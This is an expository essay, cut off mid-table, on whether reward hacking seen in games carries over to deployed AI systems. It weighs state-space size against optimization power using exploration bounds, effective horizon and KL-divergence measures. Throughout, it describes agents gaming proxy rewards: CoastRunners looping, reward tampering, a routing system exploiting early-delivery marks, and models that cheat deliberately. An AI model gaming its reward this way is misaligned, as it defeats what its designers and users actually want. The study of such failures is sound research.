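# Optimization power, environment size and whether reward hacking carries over from games to deployment

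## Reward hacking and the dispute over its transfer from games

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. Many of the best-known cases come from video games and physics simulators, and it is unclear how much they reveal about systems used elsewhere. One argument is that such behaviour will be rare outside games, because the world is too large, and mistakes in it too serious, for a system to search it for loopholes. The counterargument is that more data, larger models and better training methods overcome these obstacles.

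Most of the cases arise in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an *agent* learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. The *environment* is everything those actions affect, such as a game program, a simulated room or a road network. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely. A *trial* is one attempt at the task, together with the resulting feedback. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. If the designer instead rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to hide things under tables.

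### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard example of reward hacking, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the players' goal anyway, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent to raise its score.

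The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. But it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The game score here is the *proxy reward*, the signal that designers use to train or score a system. The *true reward* is what they wanted, a fast finish, which the proxy only approximates. Circling the lagoon is an *exploit*, a particular behaviour that earns high proxy reward and low true reward. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails to earn true reward or reduces it. In *Specification gaming*, a post from Google's DeepMind laboratory, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020)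 use the title term to mean much the same thing.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn, while in the first-hand account they were simply how the game kept score. Either way, the targets supplied intermediate reward, so the agent did not have to discover the whole circling routine at once. It earned some reward for hitting one target, more for hitting a second, and more again for circling more tightly. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it is "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent earns only the change in some fixed measure of progress. Under such a scheme, a boat that looped back to its starting point would gain nothing, but the reappearing targets gave it reward on every lap.

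Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. An agent that imitates human demonstrations would probably finish the race, since most humans do. A very small amount of human feedback on its play might have stopped the circling. An agent trained on many similar games might infer that the goal of a race is to finish, although they warned that it could also wrongly infer, for instance, that driving off the road is never serious. They called the boat's behavior harmless and amusing in itself, but they worried about its general cause, which is that people often cannot write down exactly what they want and use something easy to measure instead.

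### The argument against transfer

Almost everyone accepts that cause. Extending it from the boat to a deployed system requires a second claim, that the system will find the places where the proxy and the true reward diverge. People who argue against transfer dispute this second claim for *open-world deployment*, which means use in a setting whose states and possible actions nobody has listed in advance, such as a city street or a company's computer network. "Optimizer" below means any process that pushes proxy reward upwards, whether a training algorithm or a trained system that makes plans.

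1. An optimizer finds an exploit only by trying it or something close to it.
2. Games yield exploits because they are small enough to search thoroughly.
3. Open-world deployments have far more states than anyone can afford trials.
4. Exploits are no denser there, and no easier to reach, than in games.
5. The optimizer does not arrive knowing where the exploits are.

If all five are true, reward hacking should be rare in open-world deployments even where the proxy reward is badly flawed.

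Premise 2 has some surface plausibility. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) surveys earlier work that includes a boat race on a 3×3 grid and a tomato-watering task on a 5×7 grid. The case for premise 3 rests as much on the harm a trial can do as on the size of the environment. Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that in simulation the worst that can happen is that somebody restarts the program. Outside simulation, a personal assistant can send emails it should never send, and a robot can break its own hardware or injure a person. These risks shrink the *search budget*, the number of feasible trials.

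Suppose that a share *p* of the behaviours a system is likely to try are exploits (the *exploit density*), and that the budget allows *n* independent trials. The chance of hitting at least one exploit is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 trials, the system is almost certain to hit one if the exploit density is one in a thousand, but the chance is about one in 100,000 if the density is one in a billion.

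The formula does not include the number of states, so size itself protects against exploits only if they become less dense as the environment grows. If their density stays the same, any remaining protection comes from having fewer trials because the environment takes more resources to run. Premise 4's "no denser" is therefore enough only where trials are also scarce. The formula also assumes blind, independent trials. Intermediate reward breaks that assumption because each small success makes the next step more likely. Knowledge that steers the first trial towards an exploit also breaks it.

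### Who makes the argument

No named person appears to have defended the full argument, though several people have defended parts of it. Most accounts of it come from safety researchers, who present it as an objection in order to answer it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner discusses theorems which guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates the value of every state and updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states, until a large reward draws the agent in from anywhere. By that logic, Turner remarks, a person would have to cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. People don't, and he argues that real agents won't either. The theorems assume that an agent tries every action at least once, which would quickly kill a real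 agent. Real agents leave most of their options unexplored, so he concludes that the theorems do not apply to them.

That is close to premises 1 and 3 together. But Turner doubts a different claim, that training produces agents that seek reward for its own sake, and a boat can circle a lagoon without seeking reward in that way. He also limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from past rewards, without a model of the world, and says he has not analysed what happens when designers start from a pretrained language model, which is the case where premise 5 is harder to defend. A critic in *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that even the first limit protects Turner's argument less than it seems to, because training without a world model can produce a system that has one inside it. The outcome depends on the system, the environment and the amount of compute and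 data.

Safety researchers also give some reasons to doubt that reward hacking will carry over from games to deployment. Leike and colleagues distinguish gaming a badly specified reward, as the boat did, from *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score, but they call the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and think that ordinary good software design might prevent the problem. They also observe that an agent can only give the model that scores it inputs that it brings about through its actions, which may be hard, and that it may explore too little to reach the best policy. They still list reward gaming as perhaps the greatest weakness of their own research programme.

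### DeepMind's answer about simulator bugs

Krakovna and colleagues discuss an argument closely related to the size argument. They write that their cases involving simulator faults may seem amusing but irrelevant, because the real world has no simulator bugs. In one such case, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

They answer that the bug is incidental and that the underlying fault is a failure of abstraction. The designer assumed something false about the simulator's physics, and the agent exploited it. Designers of real systems make false assumptions too. Someone who builds a system to optimize traffic may assume, without ever stating it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Such assumptions become more likely as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

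In a sealed simulator, it is safe to assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. That assumption is false in the world, where the reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads, because an agent can act on both. The traffic system could earn its reward by giving useful directions, or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

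This refutes the claim that the real world contains nothing to exploit. It leaves much of the size argument intact, because a person can agree that the traffic network has security holes and still doubt that the system will ever find them. Krakovna and colleagues write of flaws that "a sufficiently clever agent could discover", and the two sides disagree about how clever the agent must be and how many trials it would need. Krakovna and colleagues' remark that false assumptions become more likely as tasks grow is a stronger objection, because it gives a reason to doubt premise 4.

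### The reply

In the strongest form of the reply, blind trial and error would fail in the open world, but future systems will not depend on it. Simulators, many copies running in parallel and records of how people already use a product all allow more search without real accidents. Larger models learn more from each trial, so they need fewer. Better optimizers can plan before acting. A model pretrained on text starts with *prior knowledge*, which may include descriptions of how people have cheated at the same task. *Optimization power* is how far a process can push outcomes towards high proxy reward through trials, model capacity, knowledge and finer control. On this view, one of the two quantities compared in premise 3 keeps growing, and premises 1 and 5 describe an older kind of system.

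Krakovna and colleagues say that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so improving the algorithm can make the outcome worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that developers currently find and fix exploits by hand, one at a time, while optimization pressure rises exponentially every year, so they will eventually fail to keep up.

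The most direct argument against premise 1 concerns planning. In *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, Jenner considers an agent that can devise high-reward action sequences without trying them first. Its reward comes from a reward model, which is trained to approximate human judgement and makes errors in unfamiliar situations. Developers normally correct such errors after the agent has exploited them, but that is too late if the agent finds the exploit in its own model of the world and carrying it out even once is catastrophic. Jenner is less sure that the problem is as deep for agents that cannot plan, and would not be shocked if it never caused trouble in practice.

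Others dispute premise 4. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) expected reward hacking to become more common as agents *and environments* grow more complex. One reason they gave was that real agents can check the state of the world only through imperfect perception, so a cleaning robot might register a dirty office as clean by closing its eyes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about software agents, whose tools and files may each offer a way to hack the reward and whose instructions never list everything forbidden. If this is right, a larger environment contains more exploits for an agent to find, which makes reward hacking harder for the designer to prevent.

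The argument needs all its premises, so the reply can undo its conclusion by refuting one. But refuting a premise only removes a reason to expect reward hacking to be rare, and does not show that it will be common. The research group EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it failed to elicit the behaviour when it trained Qwen 3 language models, mainly of 8 and 14 billion parameters, directly by reinforcement learning, so a model's prior knowledge does not guarantee that it will quickly discover exploits. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a shift from early algorithms that found exploits more or less by accident to recent models that cheat deliberately, but finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

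### Why the premises are a crux

A crux is a point of disagreement that, if one party changed its mind about it, would change its mind about the wider dispute too. Suppose two engineers are discussing a system that assigns routes to delivery drivers and earns reward for short delivery times. They agree about the boat and every other game example. They also agree that delivery time is a flawed proxy, since a driver can mark a parcel as delivered before it arrives. One engineer expects no reward hacking because she pictures a system that starts untrained and learns from a few thousand real routes a day. The other expects it within the first week because he pictures a system trained on a billion simulated routes and built on a language model whose training data included drivers' complaints about this trick.

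Another hundred similar game examples would not change either engineer's mind. The first might change their mind after seeing an exploit that a system used on its first attempt, or one from a game far too large to search. The second might do so if a well-informed system with a large budget kept missing an exploit that its designers knew was there.

The two may also be right about different systems. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert argues that the gap between simulator and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour in robots, because physical feedback is orders of magnitude slower than a computer's. In digital settings, the simulator is the real environment and feedback is delayed only by server lag, so he expects exploits there. Someone who agrees with Lambert can accept premise 3 for a walking robot but reject it for a system that recommends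 videos.

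## What makes an environment large for a system that searches it

A walking robot and a video recommender both work in large environments. The robot can move in a huge number of ways, and each attempt is slow. The recommender has a vast catalogue, but it can serve many users at once. Premise 3 compares the number of states with the number of trials the system can run. Whether that comparison is sensible depends on which kinds of size lengthen a search.

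### Five kinds of size

An environment has S *states*, the distinct situations that can arise, and the agent has A *actions* to choose from in each. On a 5×7 grid where only the agent's position matters, S is 35, and A is 4 if the agent can move up, down, left or right. A *deterministic policy* assigns one action to every state, so there are A^S possible deterministic policies. For this grid that is 4³⁵, or about 10²¹, which is too many to test one at a time.

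An *episode*, or trial, is one run from start to finish, and its length H is the number of actions the agent takes in it. In a game with a fixed start and no randomness, a policy amounts to a single sequence of H actions. If the agent has A actions to choose from at each step, there are A^H such sequences, regardless of how many states the game has.

Randomness makes each trial less informative. If an action can lead to different results, the agent has to repeat it and average the results. It also needs a response to every situation that chance might produce, while a memorized sequence of actions would be enough without randomness.

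Hidden information also makes an environment larger. Sensors are noisy and objects block the view, so the agent must often act on its recent history, and there are far more histories than single observations. With four actions and ten possible observations, there are about 100 million possible five-step histories (40⁵). Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of hidden information on simulated walking and running bodies by either adding noise to the agent's readings or blanking them out with a probability of one in five. In five cases out of six, a method without memory earned less than half its full-view score. A memory of up to 32 steps brought its score on a four-legged body close to the full-view level, so hidden information does not always make a task as hard as the number of histories suggests.

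Finally, environments differ in how slow, expensive or damaging each trial is. Any of these can reduce how many trials the system can run, without changing the number of possible behaviours.

### How many trials a guarantee takes

Testing whole policies one by one is wasteful because policies share most of their parts. Once an agent knows what happens when it moves left from a certain square, it can use that fact to evaluate every policy that includes the move.

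Theorists have worked out how much this saves. For a reward specified in advance, *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound of order S·A·H²/ε² episodes. Here ε is how far the learned policy's expected total reward may fall below that of the best policy. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it gives a scale and not an exact count. The product S·A appears because the agent must learn about every pairing of a state with an action. Halving ε quadruples the number of episodes because averages of random samples become more accurate only with the square root of the number of samples. The factor H² appears because longer episodes put more total reward at stake. If the environment's rules can differ from one step of the episode to the next, the best achievable order rises to S·A·H³/ε², according to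 *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023).

For the 35-square grid, with 20-step episodes and a tolerated shortfall of 1 out of a possible 20, the first formula gives 56,000 episodes, which is far below 10²¹.

Jin and colleagues mainly studied a harder task, in which the agent explores without seeing any reward and must then have enough data to find a near-best policy for any reward specified afterward. Their algorithm sets a temporary reward for reaching each state at each step, learns policies that earn it, and then runs a mixture of those policies to collect data. They prove that this task can require on the order of S²·A·H²/ε² episodes whatever the method, a factor of S more than for a specified reward. Roughly speaking, an agent that knows the reward has to learn only the average value of what follows an action, whereas one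 preparing for any reward may have to learn the chance of landing in each of the S possible next states. On the small grid, the extra factor raises the number of episodes from 56,000 to almost two million.

A deployed optimizer normally has one proxy reward, so the extra factor of S does not apply to it. The factor applies when a designer wants to learn, from a single round of exploration, what behaviour every conceivable reward would produce. Checking a moderate number of draft rewards takes much less exploration. Li and colleagues show that the factor of S² falls back to S if the rewards of interest are fixed beforehand and their number grows at most polynomially in S, A and H.

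These results give premise 3 some support. The number of trials grows only in proportion to S, but S grows exponentially with the number of details in the description. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a street define about 10¹⁵ states. The bounds also assume conditions that favour the searcher: finite lists of states and actions, a full view of the current state, episodes that end and start again, and deliberate exploration of unfamiliar states. Jin and colleagues point out that nearly all the standard algorithms in practical use explore by adding simple randomness instead, and a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant state.

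The assumption that each reward lies between 0 and 1 can fail for exploits. When it holds, an algorithm can safely ignore any state that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because the state adds almost nothing to expected reward. But an agent that could write itself an unlimited score, as in the Super Mario World example, would have reason to pursue even a very unlikely route to it.

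### Size and difficulty in 155 games

A guarantee has to hold for the worst possible environment, and most environments are easier than that. To find out how much easier, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wrote a program that listed every state of 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection and 33 grid worlds. The environments had no randomness, and each had between tens and tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. The researchers shortened some episodes to keep the list of states manageable. They then ran two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each environment for five million steps.

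Size was a poor guide to difficulty. A bound equal to S·A·H had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the number of steps PPO needed to find the best policy, where 1 would mean that the bound put the environments in exactly the right order. For the worst-case bound, based on A^H, the correlation was 0.24. S·A·H was typically wrong by a factor of 20, so it gave a rough idea of magnitude but could not be used to tell an easy game from a hard one. The worst-case bound was typically wrong by a factor of about 70 billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which offers three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps of learning, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

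Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different measure, the *effective horizon*, based on a simple search procedure. At each step of the episode, the procedure tries every sequence of the next k actions. It runs each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the scores. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and repeats the search from the next step. If an episode has H steps and each step offers A actions, the search takes H²·Aᵏ·m steps in total. The effective horizon is the exponent k + log_A(m) when this total is written as H² times a power of A. In Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, though the episode has 50 steps.

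Bounds based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with PPO's learning time and 0.74 with DQN's. This seems to be because random play often gives more guidance than one would expect. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent would play perfectly if it always chose the action with the best average result when followed by random play. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

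The paper also describes an artificial environment with on the order of A^H states in which every optimal action earns a reward at once. Its effective horizon barely depends on H. The agent needs to see only a small fraction of the states, because it can tell immediately from the rewards when it has taken a wrong action.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how long it takes to find the highest score, without marking which high scores were exploits. But a learning algorithm doesn't have those labels either. If an exploit earns the most proxy reward, it is the best policy under that reward, and the same measure of difficulty applies. The choice of environments is a more serious limitation. All 155 were small enough to list completely, and calculating the effective horizon requires such a list, so it can't be calculated for a city or a company network. The 2023 study also leaves out randomness,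 which a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), addresses.

### An exploit ten actions deep

A small calculation shows why the placement of rewards can matter more than the number of possibilities. Suppose that an exploit requires ten exact actions in a row, with 18 choices each time. There are 18¹⁰ sequences, about 3.6 trillion. An agent that guesses blindly, and earns nothing until all ten actions are right, needs that many trials on average. (It would need half as many if it never repeated a guess.)

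Now suppose that the states, actions and episode length stay the same, but the agent receives a small reward after every second correct action and remembers which actions led to it. Finding the first two correct actions takes 18² = 324 trials on average. The agent then repeats those two and searches for the next two. Finding the whole exploit takes five such stages, or 5 × 324 = 1,620 trials on average.

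| Correct actions between rewards | Expected trials |
|---|---|
| 10 (reward only at the end) | about 3.6 trillion |
| 5 | about 3.8 million |
| 2 | 1,620 |
| 1 | 180 |

The agent spends nearly all of its trials on the longest stretch without reward. If it gets a reward after each of the first five actions and then none until the tenth, it needs 90 trials for the first five actions and about 1.9 million for the last five.

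The calculation assumes that the agent can repeat what it has learned without error. Randomness increases the expected total moderately. If each learned action works only 90 percent of the time, the agent sometimes fails before it reaches the part it is still searching, and the total for rewards at every second action rises from 1,620 to about 2,600. The assumption that the small rewards lie on the way to the exploit matters more, because rewards that lead elsewhere would draw the agent away from it.

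Researchers who study reward design place such stepping stones on purpose. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considers a teacher who already knows the best policy and designs rewards that help a learner reach it sooner. Nobody knowingly does this for an exploit, though the CoastRunners targets had that effect. Whether a system can reach an exploit therefore depends partly on accidents in how the designer divided up the reward, which a count of states doesn't measure.

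To test how well theory predicts the effect of extra rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of their grid worlds with added potential-based shaping rewards. Bounds that use only S, A and H predict no change in learning time. The effective horizon's predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. They call this accurate, which seems generous, and an older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. Still, the measures that account for where rewards fall did better than those that ignore it.

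### States that resemble one another

The formula S·A·H²/ε² describes an agent that keeps a table with one row per state, so that nothing it learns about one state affects another. A neural network instead shares its parameters across all states, so an adjustment that improves its behaviour in one state also changes its behaviour in states that look similar. For example, a neural network that drives a car does not have to learn about red lights again on every street.

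This is why the *effective size* of an environment, the number of trials a given searcher needs to cover the behaviours that matter, can be far smaller than S. It depends on both the searcher and the environment. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example from a simulated control task with six action dimensions and 17 state dimensions. An agent that explores by varying its actions over an episode searches a space of 6,000 dimensions, while one that varies the parameters of a simple rule for choosing actions searches only 17, by the paper's count. A full linear rule, with one weight for each pairing of a state dimension with an action dimension, would have 102 parameters, still far fewer than 6,000. The paper finds that searching over parameters is competitive only when there are significantly fewer of them than action dimensions multiplied by steps.

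A compact rule also limits what the agent can find. If an exploit requires a precisely timed sequence of actions that no setting of the rule can produce, the agent won't find it however many trials it runs. So a smaller effective size makes some exploits easier to find and others impossible.

Generalisation helps an agent most with exploits that work in many places. In the delivery example, a city may have a million addresses, but marking a parcel as delivered before it arrives works the same way at every one. An agent that discovers this trick at one address and generalises can use it at all the others. It can also discover the trick at whichever address it tries, so having a million addresses doesn't make the trick harder to find.

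Generalisation can also go wrong, particularly when the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot check its guesses. Jeen removed all leftward moves from the records of a simulated maze and trained an agent on the rest. The agent overestimated the value of the missing moves, and after a million learning steps it could not reach either of two goals. A more cautious version, which lowered its estimates for unseen actions, reached both. An agent that can act in the world will discover such mistakes by trying the overrated action. Occasionally the action will be as good as estimated, and it may be an exploit.

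Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture generalisation. No formula in this literature gives the effective size of a realistic environment for a realistic network, so anyone who calls a deployment "too large to search" is also judging how many of its different situations the searcher can treat as the same.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the *big world hypothesis* its present form in 2024. In Jeen's summary, it holds that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately. An agent in such a world cannot store the best policy, let alone compute it. It does better to keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current circumstances, which researchers call *tracking*. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) contrasts tracking with memorization, and so evaluates a learner by the errors it makes while learning, whereas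 earlier analyses measured how much it had forgotten.

Agents are growing too. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with limited memory who must act well without knowing which of N states the world is in. Performance in this model depends on the amount of memory per state. If memory grows faster than N, the decision-maker's loss shrinks towards zero as both increase. If memory grows at the same rate as N or more slowly, the loss does not shrink to zero. Under a further assumption about how the decision-maker's initial beliefs are spread over the states, performance eventually gets worse even though total memory keeps increasing.

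*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that no agent can become large enough to match its environment. Theorists normally describe agent and environment as two separate systems, so one can always imagine a bigger agent. The paper instead places the agent inside the environment, as a program running on part of a universal computer. One world that could contain such a program is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that follow one simple local rule, where the agent would occupy finitely many cells. The paper proves that an agent of this kind faces a partially observed environment with infinitely many states, and that some patterns of behaviour are always beyond its capacity.

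The paper also proves that an agent which stops learning does worse than it could have done, but this result applies to a special objective called interactivity. An agent scores well on interactivity if its future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past. The theorem does not cover an agent that earns money for clicks or deliveries, because that agent has a different objective. The experiments are also far from ordinary tasks, since the agents in them observed only their own actions.

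Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that deep networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is correct, simulators may eventually become good enough for an agent to do much of its searching inside them.

Even if an agent can never find the best policy, as the big world hypothesis holds, it may still find exploits. The best policy is the one with the highest proxy reward, but an exploit only has to earn more proxy reward than the behaviour the agent would otherwise settle on. Training could reinforce the CoastRunners agent's route around the lagoon even if a better route existed.

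Limited capacity is not much of an obstacle either, because an exploit can be simpler than the intended behaviour, and an agent in a big world may have enough capacity for the exploit even if it lacks enough for the intended task. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) offers a measure of this simplicity, which is the smallest number of internal states that an agent would need in order to reproduce its behaviour from a given moment onwards. It treats the behaviour as settled once that number can no longer fall. The lagoon routine is short and repetitive, so a small agent could carry it out indefinitely, whereas racing a full course against other boats probably requires more states.

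Tracking a changing environment also increases the search budget, because a system that keeps learning after training adds trials for as long as it is in use, unlike one whose policy is frozen. Changes in the environment can remove an exploit before the system learns it, but they can also create one that did not exist during training. For example, a system that assigns delivery routes may never come close to the best routes for a city whose traffic changes every day. But if a software update lets drivers mark a delivery as complete early, the system only has to detect that some recorded delivery times have become very short and send more parcels to those drivers.

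## What optimization power is and how it offsets size

One routing system might detect the changed delivery times after a few hundred parcels, while another needs several million. The two systems differ in optimization power, but researchers measure this in several ways, which can rank two systems in different orders.

### How rare the result is

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed judging an optimizer by how highly the outcome it achieves ranks in its own preferences. Its optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high. A share of one in a million is about 20 bits, and one in a trillion is about 40. For reward hacking, the ranking is by proxy reward. If exploits make up the highest-scoring billionth of behaviours, reaching one takes about 30 bits.

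The share depends on what we assume about how likely each outcome would be without optimization. If the list of outcomes is finite, we can count each one equally.

The measure does not account for effort, and readers of the post objected to that. One pointed out that it does not include the number of trials. Another imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. Even if the AI vaporized the coin and then built a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin was gone, it would have exerted only about one bit of optimization power, because half the outcomes were already acceptable.

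A third reader compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task is hard and a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really is harder for someone who can only submit random guesses. It seems easy because a person sees the pattern without apparent effort.

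On that reading, the bits measure how hard the search would be for a blind searcher, and what a searcher already knows can supply some of them. One reader gave the example of a person who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can suddenly bring about very unlikely outcomes without having become more intelligent. A random ten-digit password contains about 33 bits, and one person can tell it to another in a single sentence.

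### Which policies are within reach

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* defines optimization power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". Model size, training steps, the available actions and the quality of the agent's observations determine that space. Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, which is about what an agent did, this one is about what it could do. It has no unit, and the paper varies one factor at a time, so the definition can't be used to rank a large network with little training against a small one with a lot.

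Searching more policies can be dangerous even if the optimizer evaluates each one as carefully as before. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an example. An agent has five actions that are each worth 10 and five that are each worth −20. Its estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of 2 for the good actions and 100 for the bad ones. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A short calculation shows that it will choose a bad action about nine times in ten. With only one action of each kind, it would choose the bad one 38 percent of the time, because there would be fewer chances for a large overestimate.

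Arbital argues that the same thing happens when an optimizer climbs gradually towards higher estimates instead of comparing a list of options, but concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions. If the proxy and true reward follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, the option with the highest proxy reward still has the highest expected true reward. A wider search does harm only if some of the proxy's errors are large enough to rank bad behaviour above good behaviour.

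Under this definition, finer control counts as optimization power, but it also makes the environment larger by adding actions, which raises A in the count A^S. If an exploit requires ten exact actions in a row, doubling the number of choices at each step multiplies the number of blind guesses needed by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Finer control may therefore make new exploits possible while making existing ones harder to find by chance.

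### How far training moves the policy

People who train language models often measure the distance between the policy they started with and the one they ended up with. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

D = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the starting policy produces behaviour x, and π(x) is the probability after optimization. The sum runs over all behaviours, and D is zero if optimization has not changed these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

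If the starting policy uses an exploit with probability q and the optimized policy always uses it, the divergence is log(1/q). If q is one in a billion, that is 20.7 nats, or 30 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same figure if its unoptimized probabilities come from the starting policy and no other behaviour scores as high as the exploit.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simple optimizer that draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Many papers give its divergence from that policy as log n − (n−1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. A policy that always drew from the top thousandth of the starting policy's outputs would diverge by 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 diverges by one nat less because its winner sometimes falls outside the top thousandth.

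Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples are drawn, selection can at most produce the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate if n²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, because the same output then rarely turns up twice. If the top-scoring output is an exploit that the model produces with probability q, the true divergence levels off at log(1/q), because further samples change almost nothing once selection finds the exploit nearly every time.

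Divergence from the starting policy is a poor way to compare different kinds of optimizer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

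That last possibility matters because developers often penalize divergence during training, hoping to keep the model where its reward is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how much divergence an occasional exploit adds. If a policy uses an exploit a small fraction α of the time, up from a fraction q before training, and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is about α·log(α/q). If q is one in a billion and α is one in a hundred, training has made the exploit ten million times more likely, but the divergence is only about 0.16 nats, less than a quarter of a bit.

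A proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed if, roughly, extreme overestimates are not very rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy and no more true reward. They don't prove that training finds these policies, and the two open reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors. Still, a low divergence is weak evidence that a system isn't exploiting its proxy reward.

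### How much an optimal policy must reflect its environment

Premise 3 is somewhat persuasive when the aim is to find the best possible policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much one learns about an environment by learning which policy is optimal in it. For an environment with n states and m actions, this is exactly n log₂ m bits.

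The argument starts from the mⁿ possible deterministic policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another, so each policy is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Ties occur only in a negligible set of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, which provides n log m bits of information. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same number of bits to an optimizer that picks the single best of mⁿ equally weighted policies.

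For a grid of 35 squares with four moves, this comes to 70 bits. For the street described by fifty yes-or-no facts, with only two actions, it is about 10¹⁵ bits, or 140 terabytes. A learner that starts out knowing nothing has to get all of those bits from its trials.

Few learners start with as little knowledge as the theorem assumes. It treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely initially, or at least requires a prior that treats all actions alike. An agent that knows that "left" moves it left on every square already has much of the information it needs. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, that its policy is deterministic and has no memory, and that reward depends only on the state and varies between states. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

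Finding an exploit can take much less selection. If one behaviour in a billion is an exploit, finding one takes about 30 bits, whether the environment has a thousand states or 10¹⁵.

### Trading trials against knowledge

Recall that N independent trials, each with probability p of hitting an exploit, hit at least one with probability 1 − (1−p)^N.

| Chance per trial (p) | Trials (N) | Chance of at least one hit |
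|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁸ | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 99.995% |
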